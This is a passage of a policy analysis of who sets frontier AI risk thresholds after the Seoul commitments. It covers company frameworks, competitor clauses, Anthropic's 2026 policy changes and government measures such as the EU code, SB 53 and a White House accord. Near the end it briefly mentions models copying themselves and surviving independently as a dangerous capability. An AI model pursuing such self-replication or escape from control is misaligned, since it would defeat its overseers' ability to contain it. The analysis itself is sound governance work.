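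The weights also suggest that the ratings grew out of a concern that predates SaferAI's critique of Seoul. Whether companies quantify their risk tolerance, which Campos had complained before Seoul that they don't, is worth far more points than who sets it. If the objection to Seoul had been the main inspiration, who sets the tolerance would probably count for more. The evidence doesn't rule out that Seoul gave SaferAI further motivation.

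The commitments themselves had a clearer effect, since they led to much of the material SaferAI rated. "Initially, [the companies] weren't even writing down their plans," Campos told Semafor in July 2025. By then most of the signatories had published a framework, so SaferAI could limit its ratings to those documents.

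## Who has set the risk thresholds since Seoul

Two and a half years after the summit, companies still decide how much risk from their own models is intolerable. Governments have put parts of the Seoul commitments into law, but those laws require companies to set their own risk thresholds.

### How many companies published a framework

METR found in December 2025 that only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, so at most twelve met the February 2025 deadline. At least seven were on time or close to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before 2025, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs by the end of February 2025.

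The eight signatories without a framework for severe risks in December 2025 included Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, and conditions for halting development in eight. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, so these three companies may not have broken their commitment. Still, fewer than half of the companies that promised to set out thresholds had published capability thresholds, the most common kind.

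### How companies choose and change their thresholds

OpenAI's staff write a threat model for each category of danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and derive capability thresholds from it. They consult outside experts, but an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the result. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's researchers gave partial credit for that definition but noted that OpenAI does not explicitly link its thresholds to it.

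Google DeepMind looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. This explains why some abilities have thresholds and others don't, but not how much risk is acceptable just below a threshold.

Anthropic gives the fullest account of how it changes a threshold. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, and no one else has to agree. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

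The process is fast. Anthropic's version log (2026) lists four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026. In April the company clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, after readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean two things. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

### Clauses about competitors

Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) have indicated in their frameworks that they may consider competitors' models when judging risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined these clauses in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The clauses rely on marginal risk, the amount a model adds to the risk that would exist without it. That amount depends on the baseline used for comparison. OpenAI's "High" threshold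 for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's new release can't move that threshold. If a company instead compares its model with the riskiest one already on the market, its baseline rises whenever someone releases a riskier model.

The clauses have also become broader. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, with stricter conditions. To loosen its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what a competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the competitor.

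An invented example shows how such a clause raises the risk a company tolerates without changing the wording of any capability threshold. Suppose that five companies each accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that their model contributes to a disaster. A sixth company then releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards and a 2% chance. Adding the small probabilities together gives a total of about

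2% + 5 × 0.1% = 2.5%.

Each of the five now reasons that another 0.2 percentage points would be small beside the careless company's 2%, and relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 0.3%. The total becomes

2% + 5 × 0.3% = 3.5%.

All five companies are still far more careful than the sixth, and each made only a small change. But each now tolerates three times as much risk as before, and together they have added one percentage point of risk. The mitigation objective attached to the capability threshold has fallen, though the threshold itself has not changed. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

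The threshold in Meta's February 2025 framework can move. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that once a competitor releases a model that makes the same attack possible, Meta's equally dangerous model is no longer "critical". Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

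The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards on one company's model may cost a lot and protect nobody if a terrorist can get the same help from another company's. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, but think the conditions it depends on are unlikely to hold. The terrorist would have to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. A company would also have to judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards from outside, when it often struggles to judge its own. And some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, whoever makes it. The brief compares this to aviation, where it is hard to imagine an airline getting permission to cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

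### Anthropic's change of February 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its policy now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

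In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) added other reasons:

- Its tests often can't tell whether a model has passed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either.
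- Governments have moved slowly, and American politics has turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company. RAND, a research organisation, has described the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible".

An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

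Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic has made no promise to stop in the difficult situation between these, when a careless competitor is close behind.

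Anthropic also changed its test for acceptable risk. It used to aim for undefined "acceptable levels" of risk, but now publishes a report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide. The board and the trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on how much risk competitors are creating anyway. Outside reviewers examine some of the reports and publish their opinions, but the policy gives them no veto.

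This is hard to reconcile with point IV of the Seoul commitments, which has no exception for reckless competitors. But the commitments let a company change its approach if it explains why, and Anthropic explained its change at length. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Both readings are possible because Anthropic wrote the thresholds and could rewrite them, which is what SaferAI had objected to.

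Anthropic's conclusion is close to SaferAI's. Anthropic writes in its policy that the industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 that it had determined it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, and declaring the threshold met before a model clearly passes it is the cautious choice, but Anthropic alone made both judgments.

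*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause counts against the view that a company will never restrain itself without an outside rule, but it is narrower than the promise Anthropic dropped, which covered development. Amodei, the company's chief executive, still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

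### What governments have done

Governments did not produce the shared thresholds that ministers had aimed for in Seoul. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2025 appeal, made long after the Paris summit, in which more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations called for a binding international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, no such agreement is in sight. In his essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline between the US and China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

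The three main texts that governments have produced or brokered since Seoul differ in legal force, but none sets a limit on acceptable risk.

| Text | What it asks of companies | Who sets the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Define measurable tiers of risk | The company | Voluntary to sign, but supports compliance with the binding AI Act |
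| California's SB 53 | Write, publish and follow a framework that covers thresholds | The company | In force since January 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | Not specified | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

#### The EU code

In the passage of the code that METR reproduces, signatories commit to defining "appropriate systemic risk tiers" for each risk they identify. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add other measures such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. This last condition stops a company from relying only on thresholds its model has already passed, but the company still chooses where to set the next one.

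The code may also allow competitor clauses. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let a company compare its protection against theft with that of openly available models, but it is unclear whether the same applies to other safeguards. One of them, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the code as a vice-chair. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2026, so a regulator can now question the choices that companies still make themselves.

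#### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, which leaves developers to set those thresholds themselves. The law does set the severity part of a risk tolerance, defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not set an acceptable likelihood for such an incident.

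The law improves on the Seoul commitments mainly by requiring companies to follow the frameworks they write. However, Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so the law doesn't necessarily hold it to everything in its voluntary policy. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish frameworks.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page accord. All six had already signed the Seoul commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. None of these measures sets a limit on risk. Auditors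 can determine whether the controls work, but they need a separate standard to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. It could still lead to an outside standard, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and the text mentions possible later legislation. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

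Amodei wants legislation to go further, with required risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside companies, and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. If legislators set those limits, they would be the kind of externally defined threshold that has been missing since Seoul.

### Few numbers and few outside checks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that safety frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. It also found that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks. Most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce, and there were no standardised external audits.

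These two gaps make each other worse. An auditor can check a company against a number fairly easily, but terms like "significantly help" or "meaningful uplift" leave room for argument even when the auditor has full access. Auditors hired under the White House accord may begin to fill the second gap, but they will have trouble assessing compliance with an unstated limit.

### What speaks for company-set thresholds

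Companies have an advantage in setting thresholds because they can revise them quickly. Anthropic corrected an ambiguous threshold within six weeks of publishing it, which a legislature could hardly do. Anthropic also had trouble telling whether models had passed its thresholds, which suggests that a government fixing detailed capability thresholds in 2023 would have got some of them wrong.

GovAI credits company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Without published examples, officials would have had to invent both the structure and the content. They have adopted the structure, in which a company names a dangerous capability and prepares safeguards for it, and they could add a risk limit later.

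When a company revises its thresholds quickly, outsiders can't easily tell whether it learned something or made the change for convenience. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and made it a prompt for further testing. It explained that the ability, at the level originally specified, didn't warrant those safeguards. That may well have been correct, but a company that found the safeguards too expensive could have given the same explanation, and no outside body had a stated level of acceptable risk to check it against.
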